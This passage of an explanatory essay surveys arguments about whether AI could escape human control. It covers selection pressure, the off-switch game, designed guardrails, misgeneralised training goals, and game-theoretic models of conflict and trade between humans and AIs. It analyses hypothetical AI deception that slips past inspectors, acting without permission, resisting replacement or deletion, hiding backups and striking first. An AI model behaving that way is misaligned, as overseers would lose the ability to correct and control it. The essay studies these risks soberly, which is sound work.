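The first four steps are fairly easy to accept, partly because they imply so little. Web browsers, which Hendrycks uses as an example, went through the same process, and nobody concludes from it that Chrome wants power. Internet Explorer died out, Chrome spread, and Chrome's rivals imitated it.

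The argument becomes alarming at step 5, which Hendrycks supports with a story about ordinary business. One company tells its AI agent not to break the law. A less responsible company tells its agent not to get *caught* breaking the law. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable things that are illegal, so it will generally do better. Meanwhile, managers who have checked an agent's work for months without finding a mistake stop checking. They give it vaguer instructions, then access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Companies that refuse to go along lose business to their competitors. Eventually AIs design the next AIs, and many generations of them may pass in the time one human generation takes to grow up.

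Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps to spread an organism's own information, often at the expense of others. It need not involve malice or even intentions. He gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that gets inside grazing animals by making an ant climb a blade of grass, where an animal will eat them both. Male lions often kill cubs that other males have fathered, because the mother is then ready to mate sooner. By one estimate, this accounts for a quarter of cub deaths.

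Hendrycks's broad use of "selfish" answers the charge that he imagines machines with the feelings of angry apes, but it also makes his conclusion weaker than it sounds. He counts an AI that automates a task and leaves someone unemployed as often behaving selfishly, and many products have spread at someone's expense without taking control from anyone. His argument that selfish AI would lead to loss of human control therefore depends on the particular traits in step 5, especially power-seeking.

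### Selection in numbers

Hendrycks cites the Price equation, a general description of how selection changes a population, because it contains no biology. If each copy has exactly the same traits as its original, the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄.

Here z measures some trait of an agent, and w is the number of copies of that agent in the next generation. A bar over a letter means an average, so Δz̄ is the change in the average level of the trait. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies, and negative if they tend to leave fewer.

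Suppose half the agents on a market will break the law when that improves their results (z = 1) and the other half never will (z = 0). Customers look only at results, so they order 1.2 copies of each lawbreaker for every copy of a law-abiding agent. The covariance is then 0.05 and the average number of copies is 1.1, so the lawbreakers' share rises by about 4.5 percentage points in one generation, from 50% to 54.5%. After ten generations it is about 86%, even though no customer asked for lawbreaking.

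If inspectors find and delete a quarter of the lawbreakers in every generation, each lawbreaker leaves 0.9 copies on average instead of 1.2, and after ten generations their share falls from 50% to about 26%. Catching slightly more than one in six would be enough to make the trait decline. The same three conditions hold in both cases, but the trait spreads only in the first.

### The domestication reply

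In *The Selfish Machine?* (2024), Boudry and Friederich dispute Hendrycks's argument that natural selection is likely to make AIs selfish. They grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Breeders have killed dogs that attack people, or kept them from mating, and many breeds are now meek and obedient. Competition made these dogs the opposite of selfish because those that pleased their owners were more likely to survive and breed.

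Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of "natural selection". He shows that AI meets a minimal definition, which covers the breeding of poodles as well as the evolution of wolves, and then draws a conclusion that holds only for blind selection, where no one chooses which individuals reproduce. Hendrycks sets the distinction aside because it matters little to the theory of selection. Boudry and Friederich agree that it matters little to the theory, but argue that it matters enormously for predicting which traits will emerge.

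Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction. By this test AI systems are thoroughly domesticated. People at OpenAI decided what to build and release, so GPT-5 did not arise from GPT-4 outcompeting rival language models in the wild. In *The Selfish Machine*, a plainer version of the argument, Boudry (2025) adds that when a chatbot urges a journalist to leave his wife, its makers rush to suppress the behaviour.

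AI developers may have an easier job than dog breeders, who had to start with wolves. Dogs still bite occasionally and resist going to the vet. Boudry notes that cattle still kick when people try to slaughter them, even after thousands of years of breeding. A new AI system has no wild ancestor whose survival instinct its makers must breed out, though it does learn from human writing.

Boudry and Friederich say that "domesticated" should not be equated with "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could select AI systems for killing. But Boudry and Friederich are arguing against the idea that AI systems will turn on their makers, and even an army that wants merciless weapons would want them to obey.

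### Breeders who compete

Hendrycks can answer that the breeders are also competing, so they will accept traits they dislike. Boudry and Friederich respond that airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that crash and regulators investigate every accident. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie revealed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements helped bankrupt the airline. Nuclear power also became safer over the decades, despite early predictions that competition would erode its standards.

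They admit that AI differs from both industries. It has far more uses, and therefore far more ways to go wrong, and even its designers don't understand much of what happens inside it. But breeders managed without knowing what a gene was. They got some unexpected and harmful results, such as poisonous potato varieties, but their ignorance did not make selection blind in the sense that produces selfishness.

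The comparison with airlines works best when AI hurts the customer, who then has the same reason to care about safety as a passenger. But a company whose AI agent secretly cheats a supplier, or fixes prices at the public's expense, may be happy with the agent and buy more. Pressure for safety then has to come from courts and regulators, who must first find out what happened. The domestication reply is therefore more convincing for AI that harms its users than for AI that helps them harm others.

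### What the breeders cannot see

An AI that understood how people were selecting it might pretend to be docile. Boudry and Friederich find this objection nearly circular, because an agent that hides its selfishness must already be selfish, and its selfishness is what needs explaining. They argue that deception could have a Darwinian origin only if AIs became a little more selfish in each of many generations without their designers noticing and selecting against it. They know of no compelling reason to expect that.

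The point about circularity is right if the story begins with a scheming agent, but it needn't begin that way. Suppose some of the lawbreakers on the market happen to leave traces and others don't. Inspectors delete the ones that leave traces, while the others still produce 1.2 copies each and spread as if there were no inspectors. None of them has to intend to deceive anyone, just as a moth doesn't intend to look like bark. How far this would go depends on how much inspectors miss, and therefore on the quality of testing.

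Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, two theoretical biologists and an AI researcher, raise a similar worry in *Evolvable AI* (2026). They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without human control. Boudry and Friederich draw nearly the same distinction, but Müller and colleagues worry more about the breeder scenarios. Farmers select for traits that don't affect whether farmers stay in charge, such as the taste of milk or the size of a corn stalk, but AI developers select for cognitive ability, and people can control the animals they breed because they have more of it.

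Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess programs for ability for decades, and the programs now far outplay every grandmaster without being any harder to control. This is good evidence for Pinker's view that ability does not produce ambition. It is weaker evidence about agents that work among people, because nothing a chess program learns about chess would help it evade its owner's control.

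Boudry also thinks that companies are already selecting against deception by retraining models that show signs of it. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that developers can judge increasingly complex systems only by their behaviour, or "phenotypically", and that such tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Neither side can settle the point for now, because Müller, Steels and Szathmáry have no figures for how often tests will miss such failures, and Boudry has none showing that retraining removes the tendency to deceive rather than its visible signs.

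### When each kind of selection would prevail

Selection by breeders prevails as long as people decide which AI systems to copy and can recognise the traits they want to avoid. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) predicts that people will decide which systems to copy, at least initially, because they will allocate computing resources. Blind selection takes over if AI systems copy themselves with variations and compete unsupervised for computing power or money. Boudry and Friederich call this "going feral" and agree with Hendrycks that it could be gravely dangerous. Selfish AIs would then have an advantage, as selfish animals do in the wild.

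Much of the disagreement is about cases between the two. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone with suitable hardware can copy and alter it. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry. Boudry points out that medieval crops and dog breeds also came from the uncoordinated choices of thousands of people, whose varied tastes shaped the breeds in many different ways.

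Darwin's "unconscious selection" falls between natural selection and deliberate breeding. People change a breed without meaning to, by favouring certain animals. A manager who renews the contract of whichever AI agent made the most money, without asking how, is selecting in much the same way. The companies Hendrycks describes behave like that manager, while those Boudry and Friederich describe behave more like dog breeders who put down any dog that bites. Both kinds of company could exist at the same time, so the domestication reply shows that competition need not produce selfish AI, but not that it won't. Which kind is more typical probably varies by industry, and would change if courts made owners pay for the harm their agents do.

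The two sides are much closer on policy. Müller and colleagues want centralised human control over the reproduction of AI systems, and want it to be "absolute and complete", in the words of a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research. Boudry agrees that self-replicating agents in the wild should probably be illegal. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that regulators would first need a way to measure whether a system has become capable enough of evolving to need such controls.

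Even blind selection might not make every AI selfish. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models populations of humans and AIs in which behaviour that benefits humans somewhat reduces an AI's immediate reproduction but can strengthen humans' capacity to support AI systems. In a risky environment, a mixture of helpful and self-directed behaviour can grow faster over the long run than either alone, so selection can favour the mixture. This doesn't require the AIs to care about human welfare or choose to cooperate. But mutual benefit alone is not enough for selection to favour helpfulness, and under some conditions selection favours no helpful behaviour at all.

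AI could also leave human control without competing under natural selection. Boudry and Friederich argue that very intelligent AIs would plan their own improvement instead of relying on clumsy, blind selection. That may well be true, and it would make Hendrycks's mechanism less important. But it would do little to protect the makers, who would no longer direct AI development and whose future would depend on the goals the AIs had when they took over.

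Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI systems will eventually go feral, through accident or malice. Müller and colleagues believe this is already possible, because experimenters have reported AI systems copying themselves without explicit prompting, though they acknowledge that this copying is not yet evolution. Both sides expect feral AI to be hard to eradicate, because every imperfect attempt would spare the strains best at surviving it, as antibiotics spare resistant bacteria.

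Boudry still doubts that this would be the end of humanity. He expects a long arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, because parasites and predators rarely drive the species they feed on to extinction. In a footnote he mentions an exception from the late Pleistocene, when humans drove several species of large animals to extinction. He describes that as a contest between a uniquely intelligent species and some "large and dumb animals". The species-dominance argument takes this case as its model. Boudry answers that feral AIs, unlike those early hunters, would face opponents of their own kind, the domesticated AIs working for humans. People would then be relying on the domesticated AIs to be as loyal as they had seemed when their breeders tested them.

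## The case that makers can choose what the machine wants

The design objection is that gorillas are a poor model for the makers of AI, because engineers decide what to build. This seems to give them more control than dog breeders, who have to choose among whatever puppies are born. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees did nothing intentional to steer human evolution, whereas humans will control many aspects of how they build AI systems and give them power. He thinks this difference matters more than the other weaknesses he finds in the animal comparison.

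If gorillas had designed humans, they could have started with a few weak ones, watched how those humans treated a forest, and stopped making the kind that tried to cut it down. After decades of this, gorillas would have had much less to fear from humans. AI developers can work the same way, and they have a commercial reason to, since few customers want a machine that doesn't do what they want.

People who make this objection can accept that makers will depend on the machine's aims, but they deny that those aims will be bad for the makers. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* quotes a blunt version, that AI systems would take over only if someone specifically designed them to, "Whereas we will obviously design them to not do so." The commentary there points out that this seems to dismiss the possibility that designers will try and fail. For Carlsmith, whether people will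 have enough control to get the results they want is a separate question. The objection therefore depends on a design that would work, and Russell, LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton have each proposed one.

### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell would give a machine the aim of satisfying human preferences but leave it uncertain what those preferences are. *Book Review*, an essay on *Human Compatible* from the blog Slate Star Codex, illustrates this with someone who orders paper clips. A conventional machine takes the number of clips as its goal, while Russell's machine treats the order as evidence of what she wants. If it calculates that she probably wants one metal rod made into clips, but that there is a small chance she wants the whole world made into clips, it asks her. If it starts turning her dog into clips and she lunges for the off switch, it concludes that continuing would work against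 its aim and lets her press the switch.

This design also removes a reason to cheat. A machine that aims to hear "thank you" might do best by threatening its owner so that she says it repeatedly. Russell's machine has no such reason to threaten her, because it treats thanks only as evidence that it has helped her, and forced thanks are not evidence of help.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell, 2016) turned the idea into a mathematical model. In the model, a robot's goal is to do whatever is best for a human, but it doesn't know how good or bad a particular action would be for them. It can act immediately without consulting the human, switch itself off, which has a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

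Suppose the robot estimates that the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 on average. If the robot waits, and the human knows the action's true value, she will allow it when it is good and stop it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 on average, which is better than acting at once (−2) or not acting at all (0).

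The robot leaves the switch alone because the human's decision gives it information about whether the action is good. If she pressed the switch at random, waiting would on average be no better than the better of acting at once and switching itself off. If she always chooses correctly, waiting beats the better of those options by either the expected benefit the robot would lose by switching itself off (here 0.6 × 10 = 6) or the expected harm it would risk by acting at once (here 0.4 × 20 = 8), whichever is smaller. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the human is rational, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

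If the robot is certain the action is good, it expects no harm that waiting could prevent, so acting and waiting are both worth 10. Any chance that the human will make a mistake is then a reason to act without her.

Human error matters even when the robot is unsure. Suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. In the original example, waiting is then worth

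0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) + 0.4 × (−20) × e = 6 − 14e.

If she errs 10% of the time, waiting is worth 4.6. If she errs more than 3/7 of the time (about 43%), waiting is worth less than 0 and the robot does better to switch itself off, which is a fairly harmless failure. The failure is dangerous when the action looks good on average, because the robot's best alternative to waiting is then to act without permission. The table keeps the same two payoffs but changes how confident the robot is that the action is good.

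| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the human never errs | Human error rate above which it stops waiting | What it does instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% | Acts without permission |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without permission |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without permission |
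| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% | Acts without permission |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who errs mainly when little is at stake, and find the same trade-off. They say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also considers humans whom the robot can't always trust to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with a human of limited rationality, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

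This is a problem for makers who are much less capable than their machine. As it learns more about them, it will become less uncertain and judge more of their decisions to be mistakes. If it has understood them correctly, they may have little to object to except losing control. It is worse if the machine is confident and wrong. *Book Review* repeats Russell's example of a robot that gets excellent evidence that someone values paper clips at 80 cents, although she values them at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. No amount of evidence would reveal this pattern to a robot that never considered it, but a robot that considered every possible pattern would never learn anything general about her. Russell acknowledges that nobody has a working example of a machine that solves this problem. Air Mail calls his remedy "a relatively straightforward change in approach", which accurately describes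 the idea but not the engineering.

Designers could keep the machine permanently unsure, but in the model, a robot with more uncertainty than the evidence justifies is less useful, and the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. A company that sells a hesitant assistant may lose customers to a competitor that sells a confident one.

The model also assumes that the robot can learn only from the human's use of the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself. They assume from the start that the robot wants what is best for the human. The game shows why a machine with that aim would accept correction, but not how anyone would give a machine that aim.

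### LeCun's guardrails

LeCun proposes that designers specify a machine's objectives directly. His lecture slides, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), describe systems that could reason and plan "yet are steerable and safe". Such a system would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then choose the actions that best met its objectives. Some objectives would be guardrails that applied to every task. For example, a household robot sent to fetch a knife would reject the quickest route if it predicted a collision with a child.

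TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* quotes a LinkedIn post in which LeCun compares these hardwired objectives to the instincts and drives of animals. He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails, but he also wants many simpler ones, such as not running people over. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he believes such systems would be safe by construction, and he compares the risk to that of aircraft, which careful engineering and regulation have made safe.

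This design is attractive because engineers would know where the aims were and could rewrite them. But a large language model has no separate part that contains its aims. Any aims it has are spread across billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand.

But guardrails are easiest to write when they are narrow. Engineers can describe a collision in terms of distance and speed, but no one has a formula for empathy. They would probably have to train part of the system to recognise it from examples or human ratings, and the rest of the system would then look for actions that scored well. Carlsmith describes the general problem that a measure can track what people want until something tries hard to maximise it. Railway builders paid by the mile, for instance, had a reason to lay unnecessary track. An AI system that finds solutions no human would think of is more useful, but also more likely to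 find a way of scoring well on "empathy" that its makers would hate. Aircraft don't raise this difficulty, because they don't search for actions that satisfy their safety rules on a technicality.

### Hinton's mothers

Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025 that machines much smarter than people would find ways around any attempt to keep them submissive. Egan reports in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive* that Hinton warned such machines might control people as easily as an adult bribes a three-year-old with sweets.

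He proposed giving them something like maternal instincts instead. Rogelberg (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*, quotes him as saying that our only model of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one is "a mother being controlled by her baby". A baby can influence its mother because she cares what happens to it, even though it can't outwit or overpower her.

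LeCun described Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of what he had been saying for years, which is only partly right. Both men want to build in concern for people, but LeCun also wants submission, which Hinton thinks will fail. Hinton's proposal is even further from Russell's. Hinton explained that "an assistant is someone you can fire" but "you can't fire your mother" (TechCentral.ie, 2026). Russell's machine lets people switch it off because it expects to learn from their decision, whereas Hinton's would have no more reason to let them than a self-driving car has to let a toddler do so.

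People would then need the machine's care to last. Hinton expects that it mostly would, because machines that cared about people would not want to lose their maternal instinct and let people die. A mother would refuse a pill that made her indifferent to her baby, for the baby's sake. But by the same reasoning, a machine with bad aims would refuse to let anyone improve them. Carlsmith says that preventing changes to its objectives would help an agent achieve almost any goal. So the makers would have to get the care right while they could still correct it. Hinton allows that some AI systems won't care about people, and in the University of Toronto's *How should we live with AI?*, he describes a maternal AI that also protects people from those systems.

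Hinton admitted at the conference that it is unclear how to build such a machine. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) quotes a remark he made that November, that people have to make AI "care about us more than it cares about itself". The paper takes this to mean that harming people must never become worthwhile for the machine, however valuable its other goals become. A fixed penalty would not achieve that, because a machine that loses 1,000 points for harming someone will still do it for a plan that earns 1,001. An absolute rule would avoid this problem, but a machine that could never risk hurting anyone could not drive a car or perform surgery. Someone would have to decide how much risk was acceptable, and the machine would have to apply that limit as its makers meant it.

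The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an old friend of Hinton's, told CNN that he had framed the question in the wrong way. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and says no one should be asked to give up their dignity. Her objection is to the position Hinton would leave people in, so it would apply even if his machines were perfectly kind. Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim head of OpenAI, thought it would be smarter to build collaborative relationships between humans and AI than to instil human values in AI.

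Harrison Dupré, in *The “Godfather of AI” Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity*, questions Hinton's metaphor by asking whether a maternal instinct exists at all. Hinton could answer that he needs only the result, a strong party that reliably looks after a weak one, and that many mothers do this whatever the cause. But if maternal care depends on hormones and millions of years of natural selection, its existence in mammals is little evidence that engineers could produce it in software.

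A caring machine might also harm the people it cared for. *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) discusses the writer Brian Christian's worry that powerful AI could spoil people until they became passive. On this account, good care helps people become able to care about things and take a meaningful part in life. A human mother can usually expect her child to manage without her one day, but a superintelligent machine would be looking after people who never caught up with it, and it might find it easier to do everything for them.

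### Why training may not produce the intended aim

Even a perfect description of a caring machine would not tell developers how to make one. Developers train a modern AI system rather than writing its aims line by line. They give it examples or score its behaviour, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the network so that behaviour with better scores becomes more likely. This shapes what the system does in the situations it meets in training, but doesn't directly determine why it behaves that way.

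Carlsmith illustrates this with a system that learns to find its way out of mazes. In every training maze, a green arrow marks the exit, so the system might learn to aim for the exit or for green arrows. Both aims produce the same routes and the same scores, so training on ten thousand more mazes of the same kind would not favor either one. The difference appears only when someone puts the arrow in a dead end. A system that aims for arrows will then go to the dead end, and may navigate there very skillfully.

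The makers of the maze system want it to reach the exit, and they measured that correctly. The railway builders' pay, by contrast, depended on the wrong thing. Even so, the maze system could learn a goal that fits all its training but differs from what its makers want in other situations.

Evolution is the usual example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who mainly want other things, such as sex, comfort and status, and who use contraception or stay childless for a career. Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which simulated creatures evolved an attraction to trees, which hid them from predators. The attraction was so strong that creatures past reproductive age starved rather than leave the trees.

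He gives several reasons why training might produce a substitute for the intended aim. The substitute may be simpler, as avoiding injury is for animals. Even a very simple animal can do it, while humans had no concept of a gene until recently. The substitute may also give faster feedback, since a burn hurts at once, whereas it takes decades to find out how many grandchildren someone will have. His most worrying reason, which resembles Ngo's warning about treachery, is that a system with almost any aim might behave well in training so that its makers would deploy it and give it more influence.

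Teaching the system what people mean by "helpful" would not be enough to make it want to help. Carlsmith expects advanced AI to understand such concepts, which would make it less likely to misread an instruction. But it could also use that understanding to deceive people, as a con man does.

### Yudkowsky and Soares, and the replies to them

Carlsmith says that how often training will go wrong in this way is an open empirical question. Yudkowsky and Soares are far more certain. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare an AI's preferences to the human taste for food. Our ancestors needed energy, and those who liked sweet and fatty things tended to get it. Their descendants invented ice cream, and then sweeteners with almost no energy. Someone who knew only what natural selection had rewarded would have struggled to predict either.

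They expect the same of an AI trained to be helpful. It would end up wanting things that accompanied helpfulness during training, and a superintelligence would have the power to get those things in other forms. The form it liked best would probably involve no living people, just as a dieter's favourite sweetener may contain no sugar. They also argue that engineers would get only one real attempt. Engineers can correct a machine's aims while it is too weak to defeat them, but they can't find out whether those aims hold up in a machine that *could* defeat them until they build one. If the aims don't hold up, the engineers won't be able to try again.

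One good reply is that nobody was guiding evolution to control what people wanted, so nobody could step in when people began using contraception. Developers can move the arrow to a dead end, see where the system goes, and train it again. Carlsmith suggests that they could also search for situations that expose a bad aim, and perhaps learn to read a system's aims from its internal states. Training also acts on the network itself, whereas natural selection acted on genes, which built brains that then did much of their learning independently of selection.

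Language models have another advantage over early humans. Natural selection could hardly have made people care about genes before anyone had the concept. A model that has learned from human writing already has some concept of helpfulness when developers start rewarding it for being helpful, so the intended aim may be about as easy to learn as a substitute. Carlsmith himself notes that starting with a more sophisticated system might help, and that the best-performing systems may be those that want to do the task for its own sake.

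A machine also doesn't need perfect aims to be safe. Carlsmith imagines a system that manages an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends power to only one of the two towns it should serve. That could do a lot of harm, but the system is not trying to take over anything. Makers could tolerate many such faults as long as the machine never sought power over them in the situations it actually encountered.

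Human evolution also offers some encouragement. People who use contraception generally love the children they do have, even in cities and on diets their ancestors never encountered. That love has survived an enormous change of circumstances, and Hinton needs machines' affection for people to do the same. Parental attachment has also spread to pets, though it presumably did not evolve for that purpose. Makers might not mind if a machine came to care about animals as well, but they would mind if it came to prefer something else to people.

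Makers could also choose aims that are less dangerous when they go wrong. A machine that cared only about the next hour would have little reason to behave well for years while it waited for a chance to take over. Carlsmith thinks short-term aims might well help, but he sees two problems with relying on them. Companies will want machines that can run a factory or manage a long scientific project, and training on long tasks may produce long-term aims whether or not anyone wants them.

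These replies make near-certainty look unjustified. The comparison with evolution rests on a single process that had no foresight and produced mixed results. The replies are weaker against the argument about having only one attempt. Developers can move the green arrow because they have thought of it, but a large system might have learned thousands of associations that never occurred to anyone. Developers also cannot safely give a machine real power over them to see how it would use it. They can simulate the opportunity, but a capable machine may recognise the simulation. A bank can leave extra money in a cashier's till to see whether he reports it, but it would learn less from this about what he would do with the vault if he knew that no one could stop him.

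Developers could try to avoid a sudden jump in capability by making moderately capable systems safe and then using them to work out how to make the next generation safe. Carlsmith warns that this plan might not work, because those systems might not find an adequate method either. Developers might then build more capable systems to look for one, and continue until they had built a system whose aims they could no longer check.

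## The case that very unequal parties can coexist

Makers who cannot check a machine's aims may still be safe if the machine does better by dealing with them than by fighting them. The coexistence view therefore depends on what the weaker party can offer and what would be lost in a fight, rather than on the machine being kind or its design succeeding.

Nature has many examples of peace between unequal animals. In the Ethiopian highlands, wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and leave the young alone, apparently because the wolves catch rodents more easily there. Small cleaner fish swim into the mouths of predators and eat debris from their teeth. *Mutualism*, a relationship that benefits both species, can survive an enormous difference in power. Humans could probably wipe out honeybees, but fruit growers pay beekeepers to bring hives to their orchards.

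Unlike bees and farmers, makers and their machine could also talk to each other. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has argued that people don't trade with ants mainly because they can't communicate with them. Ants could inspect pipes or clean places that hands can't reach, and people might gladly give them sugar in return if they could propose the trade.

A count of all relationships between species would look reassuring because it would include many species that have nothing humans want. Humans ignore plankton, for example, and mostly avoid jellyfish. The makers of an intelligent machine would live on the land and run the power stations that it needed first, so their position would be closer to that of animals living where people wanted to farm.

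Mutualism also lasts only as long as the stronger party needs the service. Americans kept more than twenty million horses and mules around 1915 and about three million by 1960. The number fell because tractors and trucks did the same work for less than it cost to feed and stable the animals, not because people disliked them.

### Why two peaceful parties might attack each other

Trade can't begin if one side destroys the other first. In the law review article *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that present law gives both humans and AI systems a reason to destroy the other first. Their argument concerns AI systems that have somewhat different goals from humans, can predict what others will do, and have moderate power, which gives them some chance of beating humans but no guarantee.

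An AI company owns its systems and may delete or retrain them as it likes. If a system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would much prefer a replacement whose goals overlap by 80%. Russell's argument about off switches implies that the old system has a reason to resist replacement. If it did, police, courts and perhaps the army would take the company's side. To be safe, an attack by either side has to disable the other permanently, because a damaged opponent may recover and strike back.

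Salib and Goldstein represent the choice with a payoff matrix. The first number in each cell is what the AI systems get, and the second is what humans get.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. Attacking is better for the AIs in both cases, and the same is true for humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both attack and get 1,000 each, although both would get 3,000 if they both held back.

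Fear explains little of the conflict in this matrix, because each side would gain 2,000 by attacking and taking what the other has, even if it knew the other was peaceful. But fear can lead two parties to fight even when both prefer peace to an easy victory. The economist Thomas Schelling gave the example of a householder who goes downstairs with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar just leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to.

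A small change to the matrix shows how this works. Suppose peace is worth 6,000 to each side and the other payoffs stay the same. Neither side would now attack an opponent it trusted. But if one side thinks the other will attack with probability p, it expects

1,000p + 5,000(1 − p) from attacking, and 6,000(1 − p) from holding back.

Attacking is better when p is above 1/2. If peace were worth only 5,200, that threshold would fall to 1/6. Each side's estimate of p also depends on what it thinks the other side expects, so a false alarm could start a war that neither wanted.

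A related problem in international relations is the *security dilemma*, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make its neighbours less safe. Makers and machines could easily face the same problem. People may install an off switch as a precaution, but to the machine it is a weapon. If the machine hides a backup copy of itself in case of accidents, its makers will probably think it is preparing to revolt.

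The makers' early advantage makes this worse, because they can expect the machine to overtake them and so have a reason to strike while they can still win. A machine that understood this would have a reason to hide its strength or to strike early itself. Salib and Goldstein mention the First World War and the Peloponnesian War as conflicts that arguably began this way.

### Giving machines the right to trade

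One remedy would be to give AI systems a right not to be deleted. In Salib and Goldstein's model, humans would still exploit the AIs, but the AIs would rather obey and get 1,500 than revolt and get 1,000. Humans would get 3,500 from exploiting the AIs, which they would prefer to the 3,000 they would get by leaving them alone.

This peace is fragile because it depends on the payoff for attacking a peaceful opponent. That payoff is 5,000, which is enough to give the AIs more than 1,000 and leave humans more than 3,000. If it were 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides. The AIs would also have trouble believing the promise, because humans would gain by breaking it.

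Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. Corporations, which aren't human either, already have these rights. A contract in which humans and AIs promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, because no court would be left to punish whoever broke it. But a court can enforce a contract in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. Property rights would let the AI keep its payment, and the right to sue would stop people from getting the vaccine by threatening to destroy the AI.

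In the model, each such trade is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, slightly more than it could have gained from a successful attack. Both then do best by continuing to trade, as long as neither knows which trade will be the last.

This calculation values a trade in the distant future as highly as one today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting future trades would generally just mean more trades were needed, but this is true only if the discount is very small. If each trade is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3/0.001 = 3,000, so attacking is better. Peace is better only if the discount is below 0.06% per trade. A 0.1% chance after each trade that the relationship will collapse has the same effect as a 0.1% discount. The payoffs are only illustrative, and billions of small, quick trades might well meet the condition.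 But the model supports a weaker conclusion than it first appears to, which is that trade can keep the peace between patient parties who expect it to last.

Mutual attack remains possible in the model with contracts, because a side that expects an attack still does better to fight than to wait. Salib and Goldstein therefore think the law would help partly by showing AIs that humans intend to trade.

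There is some evidence that trade prevents violence between humans. Salib and Goldstein cite findings that Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today, and that Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. Their footnotes also include a counterexample from Portugal, where the Inquisition seized the wealth of merchants it suspected of secretly practising Judaism. Foreigners became reluctant to do business there, and Portugal lost a great deal of trade, but this did not protect the merchants.

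### How strong the machine could be

Even a party with little to sell may be safe if fighting it would destroy enough resources. Salib and Goldstein imagine a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with the winner taking the rest. If each side has a 50% chance of winning, each can expect an average of 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peace that gave each of them more than that.

The same reasoning applies to unequal parties. If the machine had a 95% chance of winning, it could expect 76% of the resources from a war and humans could expect 4%. Both would prefer a peace in which humans kept between 4% and 24%. But if the machine was certain to win and the war would destroy only 1% of the resources, it would have no selfish reason to leave humans more than 1%.

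Humans could try to ensure that AIs would still lose a lot by starting a war. Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced computer chips if AIs attacked, since losing those chips would probably hurt the AIs more than it would hurt people. Such a system would also be dangerous, because a false alarm could set it off.

An AI that could defeat humans with little loss and needed nothing from them would have no reason to trade, and Salib and Goldstein concede that in that case "We are dead either way." They also recognize that an AI might use its property to become that powerful, so they would deny AIs the right to improve or copy themselves freely and require them to disclose information to regulators. Fines could help enforce these rules against an AI with money to lose, but would do little to deter one that already expects to be deleted.

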